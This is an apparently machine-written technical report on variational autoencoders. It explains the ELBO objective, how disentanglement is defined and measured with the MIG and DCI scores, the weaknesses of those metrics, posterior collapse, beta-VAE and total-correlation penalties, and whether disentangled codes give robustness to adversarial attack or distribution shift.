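# Do variational autoencoders learn meaningful factors of variation, and does disentanglement make representations robust?

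## How a VAE works and how disentanglement is measured

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. One compresses data into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the data from that list. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the model and trained it on small images of handwritten digits and faces. Training needs no labels. Researchers have since used VAEs to generate new images, clean up noisy ones, and learn representations, which are compact descriptions of data that other programs can use.

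The third use led researchers to hope that when a VAE encodes a photograph of a face as, say, ten numbers, one number will track the direction of the head, another the lighting, and another the width of the face. Such a code would be easy to read, and it might also stay reliable when the input changes in ways that do not matter. Researchers disagree about whether VAEs learn such codes and whether the codes are reliable in this way. Both disagreements depend on what VAE training optimises and how researchers judge whether a code has the right arrangement.

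### The model and its training objective

The encoder of a VAE is a network that maps an input x, such as an image of 64 by 64 pixels, to a distribution over latent codes. A latent code z is the short vector that the VAE uses to represent x, and each number in it is called a latent. The encoder usually outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent, so a code of ten latents requires twenty outputs. Each latent then has its own normal distribution, and the latents are uncorrelated for a given input. Kingma and Welling describe this form of distribution as a simplifying choice that their method does not require.

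The VAE then samples a code by computing z = μ + σ × ε, where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Because the randomness comes only from ε, which is outside the networks, the training procedure can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would alter the result and adjust the encoder accordingly. The decoder, a second network, maps z back to a distribution over inputs. For a black-and-white image, this distribution gives the probability that each pixel is white.

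A VAE also has a prior, a fixed distribution over codes that does not depend on the input. It is usually an independent standard normal for each latent. Drawing a code from the prior and running the decoder on it produces a new image.

Ideally, training would make the observed data as probable as possible under the prior and decoder together. Computing that probability for one image means summing over every code that could have produced it, which is out of reach when the decoder is a neural network. VAE training maximises something computable instead, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the logarithm of that probability:

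ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the input x, p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution over inputs for the code z, p(z) is the prior, and E is an average over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first term measures reconstruction, or how probable the decoder makes the input x given a code drawn from q(z|x). The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q(z|x) is from the prior and is zero when they are the same.

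*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the posterior. The posterior is the distribution over codes that Bayes' rule gives for this image, decoder and prior. Raising the ELBO therefore tends to make the data more probable and the encoder a better approximation of the posterior. The ELBO contains no term for size, colour or pose, so if a latent ends up encoding one of these, it does so as a by-product of training.

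With normal distributions the divergence has a closed form, which for one latent is

KL = 0.5 × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Suppose that for some image the encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for one latent. The KL divergence is then 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25), or about 0.82 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Shifting the mean away from 0 contributes 0.5 nats, and narrowing the curve contributes the other 0.32. A narrower curve increases the divergence further, so a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives about 1.81 nats. If the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, the divergence is zero, but the decoder receives only noise from that latent.

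The training objective sums these penalties over the latents and balances the total against reconstruction. The code keeps information about the image only where it improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the total penalty.

### Factors, and four properties that people run together

A factor of variation is a property that differs between data points and that a person would name, such as the size of an object. This report calls a representation disentangled if each factor has its own latent and each latent carries one factor. The field has never settled on a formal definition, as Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues point out in their review, *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020). They split the idea into modularity (a latent responds to only one factor), compactness (a single latent holds the whole of a factor) and explicitness (the factor's value can be read off the representation).

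Compactness is the most debatable part. An orientation stored as one number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, even though the images at those two angles look the same. Storing the sine and cosine of the angle in two latents removes the jump but breaks the rule of one latent per factor. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, trained several models on rendered teapots and found latents that looked like the sine and cosine of the teapot's horizontal angle.

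Informal descriptions of good codes include much more than this definition. Kingma and Welling's 2019 introduction describes a quest for "disentangled, semantically meaningful, statistically independent and causal factors of variation in data", as if these properties always occurred together. At least four properties need to be distinguished.

A code is *informative* if someone can recover the factors from it alone, however they are arranged across the latents. For example, if one latent holds size plus horizontal position and another holds size minus horizontal position, adding and subtracting the two recovers both factors perfectly, even though neither latent encodes size alone.

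The latents are *independent* if, over the whole dataset, the value of one gives no information about the value of another. Averaging the encoder's output over all the data gives a distribution of codes called the aggregate posterior, and total correlation measures how far the latents in this distribution are from independence. Independence doesn't guarantee that latents are useful, since latents of pure noise are also independent. It also doesn't rule out the mixed code just described, because the sum and difference of two independent normal quantities with equal variance are independent too. Eastwood and Williams raise this problem more generally. For some distributions of the factors, the data determine the factors only up to a rotation, and scores that depend on how latents line up with factors are then meaningless.

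In the strict sense, disentanglement means *matching* one latent to one factor. Matching can hold even when the latents are not independent. Carbonneau and colleagues note that a fruit's type and colour are different concepts, though bananas are mostly yellow. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) make the same point with hair length and gender in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. A code that stored each of these properties faithfully in its own latent would have dependent latents, because the properties are correlated in the data.

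Finally, a person may or may not be able to *name* what a latent tracks. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) treats interpretability as a separate dimension, alongside informativeness and separability. Simon and colleagues discuss a ball on a field, whose position can be fully described by its distances along two sides or by its distance and bearing from some point. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, the two side distances are independent, which is a reason to call them the "real" factors. If it is equally likely to be anywhere on a circular field, the same reasoning favours distance and bearing from the centre. So the factors depend partly on how we choose to describe the data, and any test of whether latents match them has to start from a list that somebody chose.

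### Image sets with known factors

Photographs do not come with a list of their true factors of variation, so most of the research uses synthetic images, for which the factors are the settings of the program that drew them.

The best-known dataset is dSprites, which Loic Matthey and colleagues released through DeepMind in 2017. Its images show flat white shapes on a black background. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists the dSprites factors as 3 shapes, 6 scales, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The dataset has one image for every combination, or 737,280 in total. Chris Burgess and Hyunjik Kim released 3DShapes in 2018. Each image shows one solid object in a simple room, and the factors are the colours of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and shape, and the viewing angle.

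With datasets like these, an experimenter can hold size fixed, vary the other factors and see which latents change. Every combination of values occurs equally often, so the factors are independent by construction. This simplifies scoring, but it also makes the test easier than real-world data, where factors are often correlated. Yellow bananas, for example, are more common than yellow plums. Choosing which factors to score still takes judgement. Chen and colleagues left the type of shape out of their scoring on dSprites and treated it as noise. Both datasets remain in use, and *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) compares its models on them.

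### Two scores: MIG and DCI

Before 2018, researchers mostly judged disentanglement by eye, changing one latent at a time and looking at how the decoded image changed. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) divides the numerical scores that followed into two groups. The first group requires interventions. For example, the FactorVAE metric fixes one factor at a time, finds the latent that varies least across the resulting images, and counts how often that latent correctly identifies the fixed factor. Scores in the second group, such as the mutual information gap (MIG) and the DCI disentanglement score, build a table of how strongly each latent relates to each factor and reduce it to one number.

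MIG comes from Chen and colleagues and rests on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor v it is computed as

gap(v) = [I(best latent; v) − I(second-best latent; v)] / H(v)

where I is mutual information and H(v) is the entropy of the factor, the total uncertainty about its value. MIG is the average gap over all factors and lies between 0 and 1. Take a factor with 4 equally likely values, which has 2 bits of entropy. If the best latent carries 1.5 bits about it and the second-best 0.3, the gap is (1.5 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. Dividing by the entropy puts factors with few and many values on the same scale.

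Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best latent's score to penalize mixed codes, in which each latent may hold a fair amount of information about several factors. Such a code could score well on its best latent alone, but its second-best latent is nearly as informative, so the gap is small.

DCI, from Eastwood and Williams, gives separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It trains one regression model per factor to predict that factor from the code, then measures how important each latent was for each prediction. A latent's disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of its importances, after they are scaled to sum to 1, with logarithms taken to the base of the number of factors. The score ranges from 0, when the latent matters equally for all factors, to 1, when it matters for only one. With two factors, a latent whose importance is split 90 to 10 scores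 only about 0.53. The overall score is an average over latents, weighted by importance so that dead latents hardly count.

Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor instead of each latent, and measures whether the factor is encoded in a single latent. Informativeness is the prediction error, so a lower value is better. A single "DCI" figure in a paper is usually the disentanglement score alone, as in *Disentanglement in Difference*.

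### What the scores miss and where they disagree

A low MIG has more than one possible cause. For a factor with 2 bits of entropy, the gap is 0.3 if the best latent carries 1.5 bits about the factor and the runner-up carries 0.9, but it is also 0.3 if the best latent carries 0.6 bits and the runner-up carries none. The first code keeps most of the information but spreads it across latents, whereas the second keeps it in one latent but has lost most of it. An angle stored as its sine in one latent and its cosine in another gets a gap near zero because the two latents share the information.

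High scores can also mislead. If two factors have four values each, a single latent with sixteen distinguishable levels can encode every combination. If no other latent carries information about either factor, MIG is 1, its maximum, even though one latent encodes both factors. The DCI disentanglement score for the same code would be 0, provided the latent matters equally for predicting each factor.

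The DCI disentanglement score can also mislead, because it ignores factors that are missing from the code. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Who Guards the Guardians?* by testing the metrics on codes they had built by formula from artificial factors. They knew the right answer in advance, so any error had to come from the metric. When they dropped 9 of 10 factors from the code, the DCI disentanglement score was still perfect. The score averages over latents, so a factor that no latent carries does not lower it. MIG averages over factors and would give about 0.1. The informativeness score would also reveal the loss, which is a good argument for reporting all three parts of DCI.

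Correlated factors can lower the score of even a perfect code. Suppose a set of portraits has equal numbers of men and women and of long-haired and short-haired people, and gender correctly predicts hair length in 90 per cent of them. The latent for gender then also carries about 0.53 bits of information about hair length, and the gap for hair length falls from 1 to about 0.47, even though each latent encodes only its own factor. Joshi and colleagues found that the DCI disentanglement score also drops when factors correlate. They conclude that no single metric is trustworthy in every setting, and that each fails in ways predictable from its assumptions. A code that keeps fewer factors than the list contains may not be deficient, but none of the metrics can distinguish such a code from one that has lost information. In their example of an electrical circuit, the listed factors are temperature,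 resistance, current and voltage, but physical laws let only two of them vary independently, so a code with only temperature and current loses nothing.

DCI scores also depend on the choice of regression model. Eastwood and Williams scored the same codes with a sparse linear regression and with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can pick up curved relationships. Switching from the linear regression to the random forest raised a plain VAE's score from 0.67 to 0.86. It raised the score of a β-VAE, which puts extra weight on the divergence term, from 0.66 to 0.90. The switch reversed the order of the two VAEs and changed each score by far more than the two differed under either regression model.

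Because the scores measure disentanglement differently, they can rank the same models differently. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports five scores for several VAEs on 3DShapes, each averaged over three training runs. DIP-VAE-II, a variant with an added penalty on correlated latents, came first on DCI with 0.867, while the β-VAE came first on MIG with only 0.169. The choice of score therefore affects both which model looks best and how close to solved the problem appears.

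Carbonneau and colleagues cite an earlier large comparison in which five of six metrics were correlated on dSprites but only mildly correlated on more realistic images. They add that metrics that correlate across many models can still give different models the top score. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) attributes the disagreement to the metrics' design, because different metrics reflect different characteristics. It concludes that existing metrics do not guarantee a high score for disentangled codes or a low score for entangled ones. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, found two flaws that let entangled models score well, and proposed replacements. The older metrics are still used despite these problems. For example, *Decafs* (2026), a paper on another family of generative models, relies on MIG and DCI, among others.

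Comparing two models on one score and one dataset gives weak evidence about disentanglement. The evidence is stronger when several scores that miss different things agree.

### Two senses of robustness

Robustness has two meanings in this debate, and writers often conflate them. Chen and colleagues do so in a single sentence, describing codes with independent latents as "more generalizable and robust against adversarial attacks".

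Robustness to adversarial attack is resistance to small, deliberately chosen perturbations. An attacker searches for a change to the input that makes the system fail but is too slight to alter what a person sees. For a classifier, the standard measure is adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the attacker finds no small perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. This is a worst-case measure, because one harmful perturbation is enough for a failure, even if a million random ones of the same size would do no damage. When the target is a VAE itself, the attacker tries to disrupt the code or the reconstruction.

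The other meaning of robustness is good performance under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. No adversary is involved, and the change can be large and obvious. Google Research's *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) expresses the hope that disentangled codes could provide this kind of robustness by letting a robot or self-driving car apply what it has learned to new situations. Eastwood and Williams prepared a small test of this kind with their teapot images. They removed certain combinations of pose and colour from the training set, which reduced it from 160,000 images to 142,927, and kept those combinations for a separate evaluation.

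A model can have one kind of robustness without the other. An encoder that ignores every tiny pixel change might still produce a meaningless representation of a green teapot seen from above, if every green teapot in its training data was seen from the side. Another might handle all the new combinations but fail when an image is perturbed too slightly for anyone to see. MIG and DCI don't measure either kind of robustness, because researchers normally compute them on clean images from the same source as the training data.

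## Why VAEs were expected to find meaningful factors, and why that promised robustness

The VAE inventors' papers show that they mainly wanted a faster way to fit probabilistic models. The hope of finding latents that match meaningful factors, such as size, colour or pose, came from an older line of research, and researchers in that area later took up the VAE.

### What the founding papers set out to do

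Kingma and Welling opened their 2013 paper by asking how to fit a model with continuous hidden variables when the exact posterior can't be computed and the dataset is large. They wanted to estimate the model's parameters, for instance to study a natural process or generate artificial data. They also wanted to infer the hidden variables behind a given input, which they called "useful for coding or data representation tasks", and to draw conclusions about the input itself, for example to remove noise from an image or fill in a missing part. Representation was one of several uses, and they did not require the hidden variables to correspond to anything a person would name.

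Their experiments had the same emphasis, measuring how quickly training raised the ELBO and the estimated probability of the data compared with older algorithms. They plotted the digits and faces that the decoder produced across a grid of two-dimensional codes, but did not test whether the codes helped with any other task. They discussed the quality of representations mainly under related work, where they noted that good reconstruction alone does not produce useful representations, so earlier autoencoders needed an extra penalty whose strength somebody had to tune. The ELBO already includes a penalty of fixed strength, the divergence from the prior.

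Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, developed nearly the same method independently. They wanted accurate models for prediction, simulation and filling in missing data. On handwritten digits their best model reached a negative log-probability of 86.60 (lower is better), against 91.3 for the older wake-sleep algorithm. It also completed images with up to 80 per cent of the pixels missing. When they compressed the digits to two latents, the digit classes separated into different regions, and they took this as a sign that plotting the latents helps people understand a dataset.

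Rezende and colleagues seem not to have had disentanglement in mind when they designed their encoder. An encoder that treats the latents as uncorrelated for each input produces distributions aligned with the latent axes, and some later researchers credit this alignment with whatever disentanglement plain VAEs achieve. Rezende and colleagues regarded the alignment as a limitation and offered a richer encoder that could rotate its distributions, which improved the score from 87.30 to 86.60 (lower is better).

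In their 2019 introduction, six years after the first paper, Kingma and Welling describe unsupervised representation learning as a quest for disentangled and causal factors, and add that researchers have used VAEs extensively for that purpose. In the conclusion, they still name efficient and scalable inference as their main contribution. The search for such factors is therefore better described as the motivation of the research programme that adopted VAEs than as the original motivation for inventing them.

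### The older search for independent causes

That programme goes back at least to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who argued in *Unsupervised Learning* (1989) that the redundancy of sensory messages provides knowledge about what usually happens in the world. He also argued that a representation with independent elements makes later learning easier, because an animal can learn a response to a combination of elements, such as "large and approaching", as well as to single ones.

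In *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, Barlow et al. (1989) explored a way to find such a representation. The entropies of a code's symbols add up to at least the entropy of the whole code, and exactly to it only when the symbols are independent. So among codes that lose no information, the one with the smallest sum is the closest to independence. Barlow et al. applied this idea to keyboard characters, starting from the usual 7-bit code.

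Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, pursued the same goal with neural networks. A factorial code loses no information and has independent symbols, so the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its symbols:

P(x) = P(y₁) × P(y₂) × … × P(yₙ)

In Schmidhuber's method, a predictor network learns to predict each unit of the code from the others, while each unit learns to be as unpredictable as possible. He gave the example of images in which several objects move independently. A factorial code could use one symbol for each object's position, but it could not divide one object's pixels among separate symbols, because those pixels vary together. He expected such codes to speed up supervised learning and perhaps to improve generalisation, though he described his experiments as toy illustrations.

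The pairing of an encoder with a decoder came from the Helmholtz machine, which Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel described in 1995. Kingma and Welling name it as the inspiration for the VAE. The wake-sleep algorithm that trained the Helmholtz machine optimized two objectives at once, and these did not combine into a bound on the probability of the data. A VAE trains both networks on a single objective, the ELBO.

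Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) brought these ideas together in *Representation Learning*, just before the VAE appeared. They described an image as the result of interacting light sources, object shapes and surface materials, and proposed that a good representation should separate these factors. They left open whether maximising the probability of the data under a good model is enough, or whether training has to build in further assumptions. The VAE gave researchers a practical way to try the simpler option.

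In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) concluded that his original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression and on saving neurons. His correction is also relevant to VAEs, because a code can be compact without being arranged in a useful way.

### From hidden causes to a meaningful code

Researchers expected VAEs to learn meaningful latents because they assumed that data come from a small number of causes. On this view, a model that generates the data well must represent those causes, and the encoder, which runs the generating process backwards, should recover them from any input. The 2012 paper *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* applied similar reasoning to an earlier kind of generative model. It treated a photograph of a face as depending on the person's identity and expression, and inference as working out how much each contributed.

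The premise is exactly true of dSprites, because a program with five settings drew the images, but it is less clearly true of street photographs. Bengio and colleagues made it more specific by suggesting that factors tend to change independently, and that only a few change between one observation and the next. A standard VAE cannot use the second pattern, because its training treats the images as independent samples. If a car drives through a video while the street stays still, the sequence is strong evidence that the car and the street are separate things, but shuffling the frames removes much of that evidence.

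The claim that a good generator must represent the causes is weaker. Schmidhuber noted that a single real-valued unit could, in theory, hold everything needed for reconstruction. If size is 0.37 and position is 0.52, interleaving their digits gives 0.3572, and a sufficiently flexible decoder could recover both. VAEs make this difficult because they add noise to each latent. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would blur the last two digits and leave only the first digit of each factor. Training a VAE therefore favors spreading information over several latents, but it won't necessarily put one factor in each latent. The sum-and-difference code described earlier can produce exactly the same images as a code that stores the two factors separately.

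The ELBO also rewards accuracy in pixels, and the causes that affect the most pixels may not be the ones that matter for a task. A ball that covers 12 pixels of a 64 by 64 image takes up about 0.3 per cent of it, so a VAE loses little by leaving the ball out, even if a robot needs to catch it. Similarly, in the face example, a person's identity can account for most of the variation in pixels even when the task is to recognise an expression.

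The last step of the argument, that running the model backwards recovers the causes, also has a gap. The encoder approximately inverts the learned decoder, and that decoder may differ from the process that produced the photographs. If the decoder's latents each mix several causes, even a perfect inverse will return those mixtures instead of the separate causes.

Even with the right decoder, causes that are generally independent can become dependent once someone observes their effect. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but if the alarm has gone off, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary much less likely. Similarly, a grey patch in an image may be a dark surface in bright light or a pale surface in dim light, so being more certain about the light makes one more certain about the surface.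 The usual VAE encoder cannot represent this dependence because it treats the latents as uncorrelated for each input.

The encoder may also be inaccurate on images it has not seen, since the derivation of the ELBO does not guarantee that the encoder will generalise. Rezende and colleagues found that theirs could not provide accurate inferences for new data unless they trained it with added noise, such as randomly flipped input bits.

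### Posterior collapse

A VAE can generate data perfectly even when its code carries no information about the input. In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the prior for every input and the decoder ignores the code. This can happen because the ELBO is lower than the model's true log-probability only by the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the posterior, which is zero when both equal the prior.

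If the decoder produces the right distribution of images whatever code it receives, an image carries no information about z, so the true posterior equals the prior. An encoder that always outputs the prior then has zero divergence from the true posterior, and the ELBO, averaged over the data, is as high as any model can make it.

If a dataset consists of two-pixel images, half of them all black and half all white, a powerful decoder can model it without using the code. The decoder generates the pixels in order, choosing the first colour at random and giving the second pixel the same colour. Each image then gets its correct probability of 0.5, and the ELBO is ln 0.5, or about −0.69 nats.

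The VAE could instead store the colour in a latent, with a mean of 1 for white and −1 for black and a standard deviation of 0.5. The divergence from the prior would then be 0.82 nats, as calculated earlier. Even with perfect reconstruction, the ELBO would be −0.82, which is worse than the −0.69 from ignoring the code. No other setting beats −0.69, because the ELBO cannot on average exceed the log-probability under the true distribution.

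Training favours using the latent if the decoder is weaker and must choose each pixel separately given the code. Without a code, this decoder gives each image a probability of only 0.25, and the ELBO is about −1.39. Storing the colour in the code raises the ELBO to roughly −0.9. A VAE uses its code for whatever the decoder cannot work out alone, so improving the decoder can leave less information in the code. This is a counterexample to the claim that a model that generates well must represent the causes in its latents.

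Collapse can also affect only some latents, which may be harmless. Kingma and Welling found in 2013 that extra latents did not cause overfitting, which they attributed to the regularising effect of the ELBO. Schmidhuber had similarly expected surplus units in factorial codes to settle on constant values.

By 2018, most researchers seeking disentanglement no longer relied on the plain ELBO. In *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) listed twelve methods aimed mainly at disentanglement, including the β-VAE, and explained that several of them worked mainly by adding penalties to the VAE objective. They also judged that supervision, explicit or implicit, remained key.

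### From disentanglement to robustness

There are three main arguments for expecting a VAE's code to be robust if it is disentangled. They concern different kinds of robustness, and each requires a further assumption about the encoder.

One argument is that disentangling separates nuisance variation from the variation that matters for a task. If lighting has its own latent variable, a change in lighting leaves the shape variable alone, and a program that recognises shapes continues to work. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with invariance, in which a feature stops responding to lighting. Invariance discards information, and it is often hard to know what later tasks will need. Lighting, for example, is a nuisance when naming an object but useful when estimating the time of day. They conclude that disentangling as many factors as possible is "the most robust approach to feature learning".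 Here "robust" means a safe choice when future tasks are unknown, not resistance to attack or good performance under distribution shift.

They also predict that separated representations will be more robust to the rich variation in natural data, which does concern distribution shift. This holds only if the encoder encodes a nuisance change in the nuisance latent even when the change is larger than any in the training data, or of a new kind. For example, even if one latent tracks ordinary indoor lighting, a camera flash may also change other latents.

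Resistance to adversarial attack requires a much stronger assumption. An attacker's perturbation usually corresponds to no factor of variation, so no nuisance latent captures it. Suppose that a latent is a weighted sum of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image, with weights of 0.05 or −0.05 and pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the latent by 4,096 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 2, which is two standard deviations of the prior. Random changes of the same size typically move it by only about 0.03. The latent could be this sensitive to attack even if it tracked one factor perfectly on clean images. Bengio and colleagues list smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs should give similar outputs, separately from the assumption of multiple factors. The argument needs both, because disentanglement does not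 provide smoothness.

Another argument is that most changes in the world affect only a few factors, and should therefore affect only a few latents. When a delivery robot starts working at night, the lighting changes but the shapes of doors and kerbs do not. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) suggests that a model could then adapt to a new observation by changing only the parts that involve the relevant factors. Kingma and Welling (2019) similarly argue that someone who understands what causes earthquakes can use that knowledge in both California and Chile, whereas a correlation may hold in only one of them.

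This argument covers only distribution shift, because an attacker can choose a perturbation that changes many latents at once. It also requires latents to match factors one to one. With the sum-and-difference code, a shift in size alone changes both latents. Most importantly, the encoder must represent the unchanged factors correctly in scenes unlike its training data. If it was trained only on images of doors by day, its shape latents may change at night even though the doors have not. Latents that are independent in one dataset also need not be causal, so the earthquake comparison suggests more than a VAE's training can ensure. Kingma and Welling themselves warn that when a generative model is wrong, as it almost always is to some degree, a classifier trained directly on plenty of data will typically make fewer errors.

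If each factor has its own latent, a predictor can use the few latents it needs and ignore the others. *Deep Learning of Representations* describes this as zooming in on the relevant parts, and says it should make new tasks much easier to learn. Ignoring irrelevant latents should also help under distribution shift, because a predictor that ignores the background latent should not fail when the background changes.

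Here the encoder must keep background information out of the latents that the predictor uses, and the predictor must choose the right latents, which disentanglement does not ensure. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background latent predicts the animal as well as the shape latent does, so a predictor may rely on it and fail on a cow at the beach. Ignoring some latents protects the predictor from an attacker who changes only those, but the attacker can still change the ones it uses. If it uses only the shape latent, the attacker needs to change only that one, and disentanglement does not limit how easily a small perturbation can change it.

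## The case that a stronger penalty separates the factors

In a plain VAE, a latent is worth using if it improves the reconstruction term by more than it adds to the divergence. The β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, raises that price. It multiplies the divergence by a number β, usually greater than 1:

objective(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

When β = 1, this objective is the ELBO. The latent in the earlier example, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, had a divergence of 0.82 nats. At β = 4 its penalty is about 3.3 nats, so the encoder should use that latent only if doing so improves reconstruction by more than 3.3 nats.

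Supporters of this approach believe a stronger penalty makes the code better organised as well as smaller. The latents are independent under the prior, so a stronger pull towards it should make the encoder more likely to find separate factors. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, write that well-chosen values of β give more disentangled codes than a plain VAE, but less faithful reconstructions. They also acknowledge that nobody knew why the latents lined up with factors that people would name, and they offer an explanation.

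### The code as a channel of limited capacity

Burgess and colleagues treat each latent as a noisy communication channel. The encoder sends a mean, sampling adds noise, and the decoder receives the result. To send more information, the encoder must spread the means of different images further apart or reduce the noise, and both increase the divergence. The average divergence is therefore an upper limit on how much information the code carries about an image.

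When β is large, the encoder can reduce the divergence by letting the code distributions of different images overlap. The decoder will then sometimes reconstruct one image as another, and the error is smallest if the two images look alike. Training therefore tends to place similar images close together in the code.

Burgess and colleagues illustrated this with images of a blurred spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. A plain VAE spread the two positions over four latents. Small changes to a latent usually moved the spot smoothly, but at some values the spot jumped or appeared twice. A β-VAE with β = 150 used only two latents, and small changes to either one moved the spot slightly.

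Smoothness doesn't explain why a latent should track horizontal position rather than a diagonal. Burgess and colleagues' main hypothesis is that factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. On dSprites, placing a shape a few pixels off causes a large reconstruction error, so position is worth encoding first. Once position is precise enough, using extra capacity for size improves reconstruction more than refining position further. Factors therefore need different amounts of capacity, and because the encoder adds noise to each latent separately, it can provide those different amounts only by using different latents.

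They tested the hypothesis with a simplified model that received the true dSprites factors and learned only how precisely to transmit each one. During training, they raised the permitted capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model transmitted only the two position factors. It began to transmit size at about 6 nats, and its reconstructions showed the right shape at 15.4 nats and the right rotation at 23.8. This supports the claim that factors become worth encoding at different times. It doesn't show that an encoder would separate the factors, because the model received them already separated. The two position factors also received equal capacity, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why factors that contribute equally would occupy separate latents.

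Burgess and colleagues then turned the idea into a training method, which replaces the fixed β with a target capacity C:

objective(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − γ × |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

The weight γ was 1,000, large enough to keep the divergence close to C. On a coloured version of dSprites, they raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. They judged the result by latent traversal, which means changing one latent at a time and inspecting the decoded images. Of the ten latents, five tracked vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three tracked colour, and two did nothing. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye, so the method seemed to avoid the usual loss of quality. On images of chairs, traversals changed features such as viewing angle, size and leg style, but the dataset had no list of true factors to check them against.

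*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls this method AnnealedVAE. The method's main practical weakness is that someone has to choose the schedule. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that a hand-set schedule is hard to control and may harm disentanglement on some datasets. That paper uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to increase the capacity automatically.

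### What the divergence term contains

A different explanation comes from splitting the divergence into parts, as Chen and colleagues did. Let q(z) be the aggregate posterior and q(zⱼ) the distribution of its j-th latent. For one image and one code, the quantity inside the divergence is log[q(z|x) / p(z)]. Multiplying and dividing the fraction by q(z), and then by the product of all the q(zⱼ), leaves its value unchanged. Since the prior is also a product over latents, the logarithm splits into a sum:

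log[q(z|x) / p(z)] = log[q(z|x) / q(z)] + log[q(z) / ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ log[q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ)]

Averaging over all images and their codes gives

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

I(x; z) is the mutual information between images and codes, which measures how much information a code carries about the image it came from. TC(z) is the total correlation, which is zero when the latents are independent over the dataset. The remaining sum measures how far each latent's overall distribution is from its prior. All three terms are nonnegative, and β multiplies each one.

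For normally distributed codes, total correlation has an exact formula, which *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) sets out. For two latents with correlation r, it reduces to −0.5 × ln(1 − r²). Suppose each latent has a standard normal distribution over the dataset, their correlation is 0.8, and the encoder adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each. The total correlation is then 0.51 nats, the mutual information is 1.90 nats, and the per-latent divergence is zero, which sum to 2.41 nats. A β-VAE with β = 4 multiplies this sum by 4, giving a penalty of about 9.6 nats.

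If the two latents become independent while the spread and noise of each stay the same, the total correlation falls to zero, but the mutual information rises to 2.41 nats, so the β-VAE penalty is still 9.6. Independence helps only indirectly, because the code now carries more information under the same penalty and the decoder can use it to reconstruct the image better.

If the weight of 4 applies to the total correlation alone, the penalty is 1.90 + 4 × 0.51, or about 3.9 nats, for the correlated code and 2.4 nats for the independent one. Weighting only the total correlation favors independence directly and penalizes information about the image much less.

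### Penalising total correlation alone

Two methods from 2018 increase the penalty on total correlation alone. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, attribute the β-VAE's poor reconstructions to its extra penalty on mutual information, which they think may be unnecessary for disentanglement. Their FactorVAE's objective is the ELBO minus γ times the total correlation. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE gives the total correlation a weight of β and leaves the mutual information and per-latent terms at a weight of 1. Because the ELBO already includes the total correlation with a weight of 1, the two objectives are identical when β = 1 + γ.

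The methods differ in how they estimate total correlation. An exact calculation requires the aggregate posterior, which averages over every image in the dataset. Because the encoder changes at every training step, this average would have to be recomputed each time, which for dSprites would mean processing all 737,280 images.

The β-TCVAE estimates the aggregate posterior from the small batch of images already in use for the training step. For a code z drawn from one of the M images in a batch, with N images in the whole dataset, the estimate is

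log q(z) ≈ log[(1 / (N × M)) × Σₘ q(z|xₘ)]

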